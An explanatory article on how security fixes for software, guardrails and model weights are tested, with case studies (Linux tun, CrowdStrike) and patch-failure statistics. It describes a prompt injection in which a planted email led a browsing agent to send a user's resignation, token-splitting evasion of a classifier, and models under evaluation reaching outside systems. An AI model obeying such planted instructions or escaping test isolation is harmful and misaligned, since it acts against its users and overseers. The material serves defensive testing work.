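# Testing security fixes for AI systems in isolation, and how fixes create new vulnerabilities

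## What a security fix is and how it can go wrong

A security fix, or patch, is a change to code, configuration, a filter or a model's weights that is meant to close a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its operators didn't intend to allow. A fix can leave part of the flaw open or break unrelated parts of a system that people already depend on, so developers test it in an isolated copy of the system before releasing it to users.

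A security fix can apply to any of three layers of an AI system. The first is ordinary software: the frameworks developers use to build and run models, the loaders that read saved models from disk, the inference servers that pass users' requests to the model, and the container runtimes that keep applications on a shared machine separate. The second is the guardrails around the model, which are filters, classifiers and rules that block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. The third is the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. OpenAI describes its defences against one kind of attack in roughly these terms. It trains the model to ignore hostile instructions, runs automated monitoring that blocks attempts, and adds protections such as link checks and sandboxing, which confines software to an environment cut off from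 real networks and data.

### What a fix changes at each layer

At the software layer, a fix can be a one-word change. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, the function torch.load reads a saved model from a file. Before version 2.6, it relied by default on pickle, a standard Python format for storing objects. A pickle file can import and run arbitrary functions, so loading a model from an untrusted source could run malicious code. A safer setting, weights_only, already restricted the loader to a short list of approved classes and functions, but users had to turn it on. The fix changed the setting's default from False to True. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki said only that this would "incrementally improve" safety, which is suitably modest because any user can override the default.

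Meta's Prompt Guard is an example from the guardrail layer. It is a small classifier that reads text on its way to a language model and flags jailbreaks (text written to make the model break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model processes). The classifier first splits the text into word fragments called tokens. An attacker could add spaces or break up words so that the tokens no longer resembled anything the classifier had learned to flag. Version 2 splits the text differently, a change that Meta calls a tokenization fix. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the same release also brought more training data and a new training objective, which was meant to reduce false positives (harmless requests that a guardrail blocks). If the new version misses an attack that the old one caught, a developer will have trouble telling which change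 was responsible.

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of the agent that browses the web for users of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a separate model to find prompt injections. That model proposes an attack, a simulator shows how the browser agent would react, and the model revises the attack, repeating the cycle several times. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent further, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and shipped the new weights as a security update along with stronger safeguards around the model. Because the retraining changed weights rather than code, nobody can point to a specific line that changed. The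 post gives no success rates for the attacks before and after the update, so outsiders can't verify how much it helped.

### Four ways for a fix to fail

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2012-0038, is the public catalogue number of one known vulnerability. A severity score rates how serious a vulnerability is, usually from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Databases such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) list the score beside the identifier.

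**Incomplete fixes.** An incomplete fix leaves the original vulnerability exploitable by some route. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) manually sorts public records of vulnerabilities that list more than one patch, and gives CVE-2012-0038 as an example. The flaw was in XFS, a Linux file system, which read a count of entries from disk and could overflow when the count was too large. The first patch checked the count against a maximum. But the code stored the count as a signed 32-bit number, so it treated values from 2,147,483,648 upwards as negative, and they passed the check because they were below the maximum. A correction 18 days later declared the count unsigned. The faulty patch would have passed a test with a count slightly over the limit; only a count in the top half of the 32-bit range would have exposed the error.

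A fix can also be incomplete because the same mistake occurs in several places. Qi and colleagues point out that vulnerability reports often describe only one attack path, which the vendor patches first. Fixing CVE-2012-6537 took three patches to three functions in the same Linux file, because each function leaked uninitialised memory. The study classifies such cases separately, as "multi-location fixes", but a user who has installed only one of the three patches is still vulnerable. Advisories can also be wrong about which versions are safe. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in packages for the Node.js platform, reports two popular packages whose newest releases could still be exploited with the original proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is exploitable), although every advisory listed those releases as safe.

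A **bug-introducing fix** adds a new defect, which may itself be a vulnerability. An incomplete fix leaves in place some of the old attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or influence it, so users are roughly where they were before, apart from a false sense of safety. A bug-introducing fix can create new attack surface and expose people whom the old flaw never affected. Rerunning the original proof of concept, the most obvious test, may expose an incomplete fix, but it does not check for a defect that did not exist when the proof of concept was written. Qi and colleagues found that a project's founders, core developers or early collaborators wrote almost all the first patches that introduced a new vulnerability, so inexperience does not explain these mistakes.

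**Changes to legitimate behaviour.** Some fixes work as designed but break something users relied on. PyTorch announced its new default as both a security improvement and a break with backward compatibility. Files that hold plain arrays of numbers load as before, but files that hold a whole saved model object now fail. For those, mikaylagawarecki tells users to set weights_only back to False. Following this advice turns off the protection for the files with the most room for hidden code, although the project had long advised against saving models that way. Emergency workarounds have a similar effect on users. For CVE-2023-4226, a flaw in the file uploads of the teaching platform Chamilo, the developers first blocked direct access to the upload directories and only shipped a filter for dangerous files 16 days later. In a guardrail, the same kind of failure appears as false positives.

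**Disclosure through the fix.** Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after, infer the flaw, and attack whoever has not updated. This can happen even when the fix is perfect, but it is worse when the fix is incomplete. The faulty XFS patch was in a public repository for 18 days, and Qi and colleagues note that it could have given attackers clues before the CVE was public, though they do not report that anyone used them. OpenAI faced less of this risk with Atlas because it could describe the resignation attack after all users had the retrained model.

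### CVE-2018-7191: a crash fix that broke VPNs

Linux can create a virtual network device called tun, which passes network traffic to an ordinary program instead of a cable. VPN software such as OpenVPN depends on it. A program requests a tun device by giving the kernel, the core of the operating system, a name for it. Names can't contain slashes, so the kernel refused to register a device whose name had one. Before the fix, however, the kernel had already set up a timer for the device by then, and the early failure skipped the routine that should have cleaned the timer up. OpenVZ developers explained when they adopted the fix that a timer still running at that point would crash the kernel, but they weren't sure this could happen. Suda's *kernel panic on ioctl(TUNSETIFF) with a dev name with '/'* showed that it could, on Ubuntu 17.10, and that a user without special privileges could cause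 it. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-7191* (2019) lists the severity as 5.5, or medium.

In *tun*, the note attached to his patch, Cong Wang considered moving the timer's set-up to a place where the kernel would clean it up properly. He decided that was too complicated and instead added three lines that check the name before registration begins. This was enough to fix the slash problem, and he wrote that it was "quicker and much easier to audit".

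Wang's patch mishandled the checking function's return value. The function returns a negative number for an error and zero for success. But a program may also put a placeholder in the name to let the kernel choose the number, and the function then returns the number it assigned, which can be positive. The patch treated every nonzero value as a failure, so a program that asked for "tun plus the next free number" could still get tun0, but a request that would have produced tun1 or tun2 failed. Gomes (2017), in *[PATCH net] tun* corrected the comparison on 25 October so that only negative values counted as errors. Wang replied "Good catch!" and added that they had better document the behaviour in future.

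Three days later, Eikelenboom (2017) reported in *Linux 4.14-rc6 bisected regression tun devices not working anymore in openvpn* that a test version of the kernel had broken his fairly standard VPN setup. Removing Wang's patch fixed the VPN but brought the crash back. The networking maintainer, Miller (2017), replied in *Re:* that he had by then also queued Gomes's correction for the stable kernels, because the faulty patch was already in that queue.

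Qi and colleagues write that the faulty check rejected most valid device names and so introduced a new denial of service, a flaw that makes a system unavailable to its users. Gomes's narrower account covers only names with a placeholder, and the code supports it. The label "denial of service" also needs some care, because the original flaw let an attacker crash the machine, while the new one made ordinary users lose their VPN without any attacker involved. This is a clear example of a fix that introduces a bug, but a weaker example of a fix that gives attackers a new way in.

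The original proof of concept would not have caught the mistake, because Wang's patch did reject names with slashes. Creating one tun device on a fresh machine probably would not have caught it either, since that device would normally get the number zero. Creating two in a row with placeholder names would have caught it. Suda noticed that developers seemed to have fixed the same problem in 2013 and suspected that a later change had brought it back. A regression test from the earlier fix might have caught the crash itself. Regression tests are rerun after each change to check that what used to work still works and what used to be blocked is still blocked.

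The case also shows how long systems can remain vulnerable after a fix is published. Wang's patch is dated 13 October 2017, and the notice that added it to the older 3.18 kernel line, *tun* (2017), is dated 16 November. Ubuntu's kernel was still vulnerable when Suda reported the crash, although he could trace the fix to a public kernel release. He asked whether he could disclose the problem since the fix was already public, but an Ubuntu developer asked him to wait because the kernel team had used up its time on patches for Spectre, a processor flaw. NVD's *CVE-2018-7191 Detail* did not appear until 17 May 2019, nineteen months after the patch.

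That record links both patches and labels each "Patch", without indicating that one repairs the other. A comment under Suda's report describes Gomes's change as "a bugfix for the fix". *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, claims that CVE references never include later corrections. That claim is too strong, since this record does include one, but an administrator who applied only the first linked patch would have fixed the crash and broken the VPN. Dumazet later removed Wang's check from the kernel in *Revert "tun"*, after a change to the error handling had made it unnecessary.

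### Why code and models need different tests

A reviewer can see from the code that once the XFS count is unsigned, none of its 4.3 billion possible values can be negative, without running a test. But reading can miss errors. Wang chose his three lines partly because they were easy to audit, and the error still got through because it depended on the undocumented behaviour of a function elsewhere. Code also usually behaves deterministically, meaning that the same input in the same state gives the same result, so a tester can learn a good deal from one run of a proof of concept. The exceptions mostly involve timing, as with the tun crash, where Suda warned that a single run was mostly, though not always, enough to trigger it.

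Language models offer neither advantage. No reviewer can confirm that a model will ignore a planted email by reading its billions of weights. The software also normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful action on the next. A tester can therefore only sample the model's behaviour and estimate how often the attack works.

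If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works once in a hundred tries, twenty attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would usually declare the flaw closed. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 300 attempts. An attacker who sends the same email to ten thousand inboxes can expect about a hundred successes at that rate of one in a hundred.

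Those 300 attempts test only one wording of one attack. Operators can remove most of the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but an attacker can still rephrase the email or move the instruction to a calendar invitation or a web page. OpenAI calls the range of places where its agent may encounter hostile instructions "effectively unbounded", concedes that deterministic guarantees are challenging for prompt injection, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Testers of a retrained model therefore have to run each attack repeatedly and try a range of different attacks.

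A classifier such as Prompt Guard falls in between. It normally gives the same text the same score, so one run is enough to show whether it catches that text. A tester has to try other texts to find out which ones it misses.

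## How an update is tested before release

Developers test a security fix in stages, starting in a sealed-off copy of the system and ending with real users. The tester reproduces the flaw, applies the fix and attacks the fixed version. These attacks begin with the original proof of concept and variants of it, followed by every other attack on file. If they all fail, the tester checks that ordinary use still works, runs the new version on copies of live requests, and releases it to a small group of users before everyone else. New model weights usually need all of these steps because nobody can read the weights to see what changed, though a one-line code change may need fewer.

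### What a test environment has to keep out and what it has to copy

A sandbox has to stop a failure inside it from harming anything outside. A staging environment is a copy of the production system, which real users rely on, and it has to be similar enough for test results to apply to production. These aims conflict because every real connection or record makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous.

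Testers first block all outgoing network connections, then permit the few that a test needs. This is because a proof of concept for a code-execution flaw runs real code, and a browsing agent that falls for a planted instruction may send a real email. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends firewalls with such allow lists and advises operators to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel. Container software can also have flaws that let an attacker escape, as happened with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, so a container is a poor place to test an attack on containers.

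Credentials matter almost as much, because a test system with a working production password could cause damage through a single permitted connection. Test accounts should have keys that work only in the test environment. Keys also get left behind in configuration files and logs, which is presumably why *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) tells developers to continuously monitor every environment for secrets stored as readable text.

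Real user records contain the odd spellings, huge files and half-finished requests that break software, which invented test records tend to lack. But copying this production data into a test system creates another place it can leak from. Booth and colleagues allow production data in development only within environments the organisation has approved for it.

Hardware and software versions have to match production too. A tester who tried to reproduce the unsafe torch.load default on PyTorch 2.6 would find nothing wrong, although a production server still on 2.5 would be vulnerable. For a model, the tester also has to copy the system prompt, the tools the model can call, the guardrail's threshold and the randomness setting. A different processor or lower numerical precision can slightly change the model's token probabilities, which occasionally turns a refusal into an answer.

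Isolated test environments can fail to contain a model. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 both describe models under evaluation reaching other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured test environments. Testers should therefore check the isolation before a test starts and monitor it throughout.

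### Reproducing the flaw and applying the fix

The tester first runs the proof of concept against the unfixed version to confirm that the attack works in the test environment. Without this step, the attack's failure after the fix would not show that the fix works, because a missing library, a different version or a blocked port could have caused the failure.

For a language model, the tester needs to know how often an attack worked before the fix, because one success isn't a sufficient baseline. If the attack worked 40 times in 100 before the fix and never in 100 tries afterwards, something has clearly changed. If it worked only about once in 100 tries before the fix, 100 failed attempts in a row would occur about 37% of the time even without the fix. The same reasoning applies to code flaws that depend on timing, such as the tun crash.

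Reproducing the flaw in a sandbox confirms only the attack route that the reporter found. If the sandbox lacks the data or privileges that an attacker would find in production, the test also can't show how serious the flaw is there.

Then the tester applies the fix. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to confirm a patch's authenticity and integrity before testing it, since it may come from a rogue source or have been tampered with in transit. The guide also notes that some patches take effect only after a restart or a change of settings. A tester who skips that step is still testing the old version. It's equally important to test the exact file that will ship, because a program rebuilt after the test is, strictly, a different program.

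Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing an update may alter existing security settings and so "inadvertently create a new security problem while fixing the original one". Comparing the full configuration before and after installation is an easy way to catch altered settings, but it won't reveal a setting whose meaning changed while its name and value stayed the same.

### Rerunning the attack and its variants

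If the original proof of concept still works, the fix has failed and the tester can stop. If it no longer works, the fix may have blocked only that route, so testers need to look for variants before attackers do. A variant is a vulnerability that has the same root cause as a known one but is reached by another route.

For code, the best test variants are based on the cause of the flaw rather than the attack that revealed it. For the XFS overflow, a tester would try oversized counts from across the 32-bit range and search the program for other instances of the same mistake. NIST's general framework for secure development includes reviewing software for similar vulnerabilities to remove the whole class. In the AI version of the framework, Booth and colleagues rate this task as medium priority and add no advice specific to models. Such advice would be useful because an attacker can reword a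 prompt in far more ways than anyone can call a function.

For models, the arithmetic from the previous section also shows how much a clean result proves. As an illustration, suppose that a tester runs 300 independent trials against a retrained model and none succeeds. The highest true success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

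which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. So the attack may still work nearly once in a hundred tries. "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most about one such test in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely the fix was to work in the first place.

With zero successes in n trials, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

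The 1% limit assumes that the 300 trials are independent. Suppose they consist of 30 wordings, each run ten times, and the model treats each wording the same way every time. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10%. Even with 300 different wordings, the 1% limit applies only to the tester's own collection of attacks. A determined attacker who keeps revising whatever nearly worked may succeed much more often.

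### The suite of known attacks

A fix for one attack can make an earlier one work again, so testers also rerun every recorded attack. For code, they use regression tests built from past vulnerabilities. For a guardrail or a model, they usually use a large collection of harmful prompts, and developers are tempted to reduce the results to one percentage.

Suppose a test suite contains 1,000 known attacks. The old guardrail blocks 950 of them and the new one blocks 960, yet 25 attacks that the old one blocked now succeed.

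| | New guardrail blocks | New guardrail misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guardrail blocked | 925 | 25 | 950 |
| Old guardrail missed | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The score has risen from 95% to 96%, but 25 of the 40 attacks that now get through were blocked before the update. A developer who looks only at the score will miss this and ship the update. The update also blocks 35 attacks that used to get through, and whether that makes up for the 25 new ones depends on what the attacks produce. If the 35 produced rude jokes and the 25 produce working malware, the old guardrail was better. The tester has to read the 25 and find out what they have in common, which may be a language, a file format or a way of splitting words.

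The gain of ten is also weak evidence about attacks outside the suite. The guardrails differ on only 60 attacks, and if each of those had been equally likely to go either way, a gap of ten or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. Within the suite, all 25 regressions are real if the guardrail always gives the same answer to the same text. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, however, so some of the 25 may be noise. An attack that succeeds half the time under both versions will appear to change in half of all single-run comparisons, so the tester should rerun each apparent regression before blaming the update.

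A test suite cannot include attacks that nobody has recorded, and it can lose its value if the developer also trains the model on it. NIST's framework for AI includes adversarial samples (inputs built to make a model fail) in both the training data and the test data, which is sensible as long as the samples are different. If the developer retrains a model on a set of attacks and then tests it with the same set, a perfect score shows mainly that the model learned those examples, so some attacks have to stay out of training entirely.

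### Tests of normal use, and shadow mode

The tests so far have all been attacks, so a system that refused every request would pass them. Tests of normal use catch this failure, and could also have caught the VPN fault in Wang's first patch. For a guardrail, the most useful harmless requests to test are those that resemble attacks, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a student's question about how phishing works.

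Such tests can cover only the uses and configurations that somebody wrote down. TechTarget's *What is patch management?* points out that vendors can't try the "infinite possible configurations" in which customers will run a patch, and that some faults appear only when several events coincide. Testing therefore has to continue outside the laboratory.

In shadow mode, the operator sends each live request to both the old version and the new one. Users see only the old version's answers, while the operator records the new version's and compares the two. This tests the update on the full variety of real requests without letting its bad answers reach users. It is very good at finding crashes, slow responses and false positives. If the new guardrail blocks requests that the old one let through, a reviewer can read a sample and judge which decision was right.

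Shadow mode is much worse at finding missed attacks, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks and the operator can't always recognise them. Users also don't see the updated system's answers, so the operator doesn't learn whether they would have rephrased a blocked request or given up.

Shadow mode is harder to use with agents, because they take actions as well as answer. If the old version and the shadow version both send an email, the recipient gets two, so the operator has to replace the shadow version's tools with simulated ones. From the first action on which the two versions differ, the simulated tools return made-up results, and the rest of the run no longer tests the update under real conditions. Shadow mode is therefore most informative for classifiers and single answers, and less informative for agents that carry out long tasks. It also creates a second stream of private user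 data, which needs the same protection as the first.

### Canary release, widening and rollback

In a canary release, the operator gives the update to a small share of traffic or machines and stops the rollout if measurements worsen. This is the first test in which the new version's behaviour has real consequences. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest starting with technically knowledgeable staff for a few days, then moving to a larger group of volunteers for a few weeks. Ideally, they write, the volunteers should be representative of everyone who will eventually get the patch. System administrators alone are a poor sample, since they tend to have newer machines and to work around faults without reporting them.

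The size of the canary determines which faults it can find. As an illustration, take a fault that hits one request in 10,000 at random, and a canary of 10,000 requests. The chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a fault affects one in 10,000 requests, a canary release that handles 10,000 requests will miss it more than a third of the time, even though the expected number of failures is one. The canary would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. A service that handles ten million requests a day would hit the fault about a thousand times on the first day of full release.

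Even if the fault occurs during the canary, operators may not notice it. If ten requests in 10,000 already fail for other reasons, an eleventh will hardly stand out on a chart. Operators can compare the canary with a control group of the same size that still runs the old version, and they can set an alarm for any new type of error. Neither method helps much when a guardrail silently lets an attack through, because a successful attack often looks like a normal request.

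Some faults consistently affect only certain machines. For example, an update may crash every machine with a particular driver and no others. A canary group will reveal this fault almost at once if it includes one of those machines, but otherwise will miss it, however large the group is. For catching such faults, the variety of machines in the group matters more than the number.

A longer canary gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, and the published fix may already have shown them where it is. Souppaya and Scarfone note that quicker deployment narrows the attackers' window but raises the risk of disruption, while testing lowers that risk but widens the window and "still might miss problems". For emergencies, they suggest keeping the canary but shortening it to between a few minutes and a few hours, which is long enough to catch a corrupted file or a crash on start-up but far too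 short to catch a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

The operator widens the release in steps as long as the measurements hold. If they worsen, the operator can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The NSA and its partners recommend preparing automated rollback to the last known good state, with a person involved as a failsafe. They also advise archiving each model release with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that the operator can check that the restored weights are the right ones.

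Rolling back a security fix restores the original vulnerability, which may by then be public knowledge. An operator therefore needs a stopgap ready, such as disabling the vulnerable feature or isolating the affected machine from others. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to plan such mitigations in advance, in part because a patch may not correct the vulnerability or may disrupt other software.

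### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent an update to sensors on Windows machines. More than eight million of those machines went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The update contained new detection rules, not a fix for a known vulnerability, and CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from the sensor's AI models. The case is still relevant because operators often update guardrails the same way, by sending new rules as data to software that is already running.

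The fault began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Each rule built on the template set a condition for every field. The mismatch caused no error as long as the condition for the 21st field was a wildcard, which matches anything.

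CrowdStrike had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal operation, and every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. On 5 March the template passed a stress test in a staging environment with a variety of operating systems and workloads, but that rule also used the wildcard, which matches any possible value. CrowdStrike released the first real rule that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

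One of the two rules released on 19 July set a specific condition for the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the rule against the template's definition, which specified 21 fields, and passed it without checking it against the sensor itself. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Windows crashed too, because that part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike had designed the component that reads the rules to cope with faulty content, but it could not handle this error.

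CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why the update went out so widely. New versions of the sensor itself went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these steps because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. Any Windows machine that had sensor version 7.11 or later and was online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC could receive the file, even if the customer had chosen to stay on an older version.

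CrowdStrike writes that it relied on the March stress test, the validator's checks and the success of the earlier rules. None of the three involved running the sensor with a specific condition in the 21st field, so they all missed the same case, and more tests of the same kind would have missed it too.

Testing the update on one computer would very probably have revealed the fault. If CrowdStrike had loaded the new file on a computer with a current sensor, the computer would have crashed the next time Windows reported a message between programs. Even a very small canary release would have revealed the fault, because it occurred consistently, unlike a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

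CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but could not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor stores such files on disk and its driver loads early in start-up, so an affected machine could crash again before anyone repaired it. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July. Automated rollback therefore works least well for updates that disable the machine that must receive the correction.

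On 25 July, CrowdStrike's engineers added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and they also corrected the number of inputs to 21. The company planned to make both fixes available for all affected versions by 9 August. Since 27 July, its build tools have rejected any template with the wrong number of inputs. Automated tests now try a specific condition in every field of every template.

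Those changes address this particular mistake. Other, more valuable changes should also catch mistakes nobody has thought of yet. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, not only the first for each template, and releases rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period between them. Customers can also decide when and where to install rule updates. The waiting period will delay protection against new attacks, which is why CrowdStrike originally skipped these stages.

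CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company and an outside reviewer found no way for an attacker to exploit the bug. The update caused an enormous loss of service but, as far as is known, did not give attackers a way in.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST recommended canary releases in April 2022, more than two years before the CrowdStrike outage. The recommendation appears in Special Publication 800-40, revision 4 (Souppaya and Scarfone), a guide for organisations that install other companies' patches. That advice would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, who had no control over when detection rules arrived. The guide also suggests that buyers ask vendors, before purchase, how they test their patches. Customers who asked CrowdStrike this might have learned that it treated sensor releases and rule updates differently.

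The guide is less strict about other tests, saying only that an organisation "may" test a patch before deployment. For routine patches, it treats the canary group as the test. This is realistic for an ordinary company with thousands of programs to update, but it would be a poor standard for the company that writes the patch.

NIST's main document for AI developers is Special Publication 800-218A (Booth et al., July 2024). It gives high priority to separating the development, training and test environments, and to testing models for vulnerabilities. It recommends that developers retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new data sources, and that they consider automating the tests as part of regression testing. Developers should also set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. The publication does not cover deployment or operation,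 so it gives no advice on shadow mode or canary releases.

*Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes the NSA's April 2024 guidance as best practice for deploying and operating AI systems that someone else developed. Under the guidance, operators should inspect a new model in a secure development zone before using it in the main network, and test it thoroughly after any modification, including with adversarial attacks. Before redeploying an updated model, they should run a full evaluation and check that accuracy, performance and security are "within acceptable limits". The guidance leaves those limits to the operator. A guardrail that blocked ten more attacks overall after an update, but missed 25 it used to block, could pass or fail depending on whether the operator had set a limit for the total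 or for each attack.

None of these documents describes the whole sequence of stages for a company that trains its own model and offers it to the public. The NIST profile for AI stops before deployment, the NSA guidance is mainly for operators of other people's models, and the patching guide is for organisations that install patches. Such a company can piece together most of the stages from the three.

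On 27 August 2025, NIST (2025) issued release 5.2.0 of Special Publication 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. The release focuses on making updates and patches more secure and reliable. When an update fails, NIST now specifies a review to find the cause, followed by a plan of action that the organisation carries out.

In December 2025, NIST published *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft revision of its general framework for secure development. It adds a practice on robust and reliable updates, which NIST summarises as ensuring that vendors test updates and deliver them responsibly, preferably with customers controlling installation. This closely matches the changes CrowdStrike made after its outage. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but the draft is still the newest entry in the news list on its *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

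## How often security fixes fail

Nobody knows what share of all security fixes fail. Two broad studies of open-source software suggest failure rates of about 3% and 11%, and much of the difference comes from how thoroughly the researchers looked for later corrections. Both studies cover only publicly recorded flaws and probably miss many failures.

### Two estimates of the failure rate

A record in the National Vulnerability Database usually links to the code changes that fixed the flaw. If it links to several, the first fix may have failed. Qi and colleagues looked for such records among the CVEs published up to May 2025. Of the 25,113 CVEs that linked to a change in a public Git repository, 1,646 had more than one patch.

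Three security researchers sorted the 1,646 by hand, each working through all of them separately before they discussed their disagreements. The most common reason for a second patch was harmless. In 830 records, the flaw existed in several versions of a program or in several projects, and each needed its own patch. In another 128, one of the changes only updated a changelog, a test or other supporting material. But 641 records included an incomplete fix and 119 included a bug-introducing fix, with some records in more than one category. As shares of all the CVEs, these are

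641 / 25,113 ≈ 2.6% and 119 / 25,113 ≈ 0.5%.

As shares of the 1,646 records with several patches, the same counts come to 39% and 7%.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, found higher rates. They collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects. They too began with the database's links, which connected 11.5% of the CVEs to several changes in a single project. They then searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the CVE number or the original fix, which raised the share to 22%.

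For 242 of those CVEs, developers had made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson assumed these were single fixes delivered in pieces. They drew a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440 and read the changes. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with both problems in four cases. In the other 11, the later changes were harmless additions such as tests or documentation.

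The 440 CVEs make up 14.2% of the total, so Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of all security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce errors. Allowing for the overlap, about 11% fail in at least one of these ways. With a sample of only 50, sampling error alone could put the 7% anywhere from about 5.5% to 9%, and the 5% from about 3% to 7%.

The two studies' results differ even more than these percentages indicate, because Qi and colleagues counted same-day corrections and Li and Paxson did not. Among the incomplete fixes that Qi and colleagues give dates for, 65% had their last patch within a day of the first. Without those cases, their 2.6% would fall to about 0.9%, roughly an eighth of Li and Paxson's figure.

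The most likely explanation is that Qi and colleagues relied on the database's own links. Li and Paxson point out that the database's analysts are unlikely to keep following a CVE after they publish the record, so a correction that arrives months later often goes unlinked. This can't be the full explanation, because Li and Paxson found more CVEs with several changes even before they searched the project histories. Developers may also have become more careful since 2016, when Li and Paxson's data end, but neither study tests this.

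Security fixes don't seem unusually error-prone. Li and Paxson cite earlier studies in which 9% of ordinary bug fixes in three Java projects and 15% to 25% in several Linux variants were bad. Security fixes are also smaller, with a median of 7 changed lines against 16 for other bug fixes, and a small change leaves less room for mistakes. Li and Paxson still don't conclude that security fixes are safer, because they expect their own count of bad security fixes to be too low.

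### Where "34%" and "52%" come from

Later work gives much higher numbers. Reis, Abreu and Cruz (2021) write in *Fixing Vulnerabilities Potentially Hinders Maintainability* that 34% of security patches introduce new problems and 52% are incomplete. They cite Li and Paxson, in whose paper these percentages are the 17 and the 26 out of the sample of 50.

That sample included only CVEs whose developers had returned to the code more than a day after the first change, so using it to describe all patches would overstate how often they fail. The same paper's percentages for all security fixes are the 5% and 7% given above.

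The larger figures can't describe the whole dataset. If someone had found and corrected an incomplete fix for 52% of the 3,094 CVEs, that would be about 1,600 CVEs, but Li and Paxson found only 682 with more than one change of any kind.

"New problems" also covers more than new vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson counted any new error that a later change had to repair, so a fix that broke people's VPNs, as in CVE-2018-7191, would count. The main result of Reis and colleagues is that 41.9% of the 969 security patches they scored lowered the code's maintainability score, which measures how easily developers can understand and change the code. A patch that lowers this score can still close the flaw completely.

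*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much smaller mistake when it cites the same source for a failure rate of 12%. That figure apparently comes from adding 7% and 5%, which counts the overlap twice.

### How long a failed fix stays in place

Qi and colleagues measured the time from the first patch to the last, and had usable dates for most of the failed fixes.

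| Time from first to last patch | Incomplete fixes | Bug-introducing fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 336 (65%) | 48 (49%) |
| 1 to 30 days | 145 (28%) | 43 (44%) |
| 30 to 360 days | 33 (6%) | 5 (5%) |
| More than 360 days | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total with dates | 518 | 97 |

The other studies found much longer delays than these. In Li and Paxson's sample, the median delay was about six months for incomplete fixes and 33 days for fixes that introduced errors. Liu and colleagues collected 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel, most of which went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days.

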